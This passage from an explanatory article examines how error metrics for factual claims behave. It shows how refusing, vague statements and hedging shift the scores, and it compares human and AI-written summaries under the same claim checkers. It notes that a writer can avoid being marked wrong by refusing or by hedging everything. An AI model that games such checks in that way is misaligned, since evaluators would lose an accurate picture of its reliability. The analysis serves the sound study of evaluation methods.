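Writers can also change their scores by committing to less. The table shows how several choices affect the scores when each unsupported claim counts as an error. In the last four rows, the answer also contains some supported claims.

| What the writer does | Errors per answer | Errors per 100 words | Errors per claim | F1 at K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
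| Adds a vague statement that the checker skips | same | lower | same | same |
| Adds a vague statement that the checker calls unsupported | higher | higher | higher | lower |
| Adds "probably" to a false claim, and the checker ignores it | same | slightly lower | same | same |
| Adds "probably" to a false claim, and the checker skips the claim | lower | lower | lower | higher |

A refusal gets a perfect score on a count of errors but no credit on a count of right answers. For questions with a single right answer, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* distinguishes right answers, errors and abstentions, and treats errors as worse than abstentions. On a test of short factual questions, one of OpenAI's models declined to answer 52% of the time and another only 1%.

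The data often omit questions that people chose not to answer. A doctor on a forum who doesn't know the answer can choose not to reply, while researchers usually make the model answer every question in their sample. The human error rate then covers only questions that someone felt able to answer. Researchers could give people and models the same questions and let both decline to answer.

Vague statements can add to the count of errors or be left out of it. Song and colleagues' annotators couldn't verify a claim about "a systematic review" published in 2019 because it didn't specify which review, so it would have counted as unsupported. A sentence such as "many factors play a role" might never be checked.

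Hedged claims need to be counted separately because hedges affect what readers believe. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, "I am not sure" lowered readers' confidence considerably. A checker that removes "probably" counts an honest guess that proves wrong the same as a confident falsehood. But if the checker skips every hedged claim, a writer can avoid being marked wrong by hedging everything. Reporting error rates separately for confident and hedged claims would show whether a writer hedges the claims that are more likely to be wrong.

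### People and models under the same checker

According to *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026), little research has looked directly at the factual errors people make in writing. However, in a large comparison, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) applied the same procedure to human and AI summaries of novels, news, scientific papers, talks and European laws. The AI summaries came from five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Liu and colleagues used four claim-checking methods, including Song and colleagues', and allowed both the original document and web pages as evidence.

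The human summaries scored higher with all four methods, by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. They were also shorter relative to the original documents. If they contained no more claims than the models' summaries, they had both a smaller share of unsupported claims and fewer of them per summary, so the reversal in the invented example would not occur here. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues don't report the number of claims per summary, so we can't confirm this.

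When the researchers allowed only the original document as evidence, people kept their lead on four of the five collections but lost it on news articles about scientific papers, where they scored 0.69 and the models averaged 0.74. Journalists often add background that is true but not in the paper, and this check counts it as unsupported. *VeriFact* (2025) describes the same problem with clinical summaries. The clinicians' text contained information missing from the records used for checking, while the model had written its summaries from those records.

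Adding web pages restored the human lead on science news, but it may also have biased the results toward people. The human articles were already public, so a search could have returned the article being checked as evidence for its own claims. The researchers also collected 120 new human summaries that no search could have found, but they report only readers' ratings of these, not claim-checking results. Running the checkers on these summaries would help show how much of the restored lead came from true background information.

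Summaries are also an easier case than open questions, because both writers work from the same document. No study seems to have given people and current models the same open questions and reported errors per answer, per word and per claim for both.
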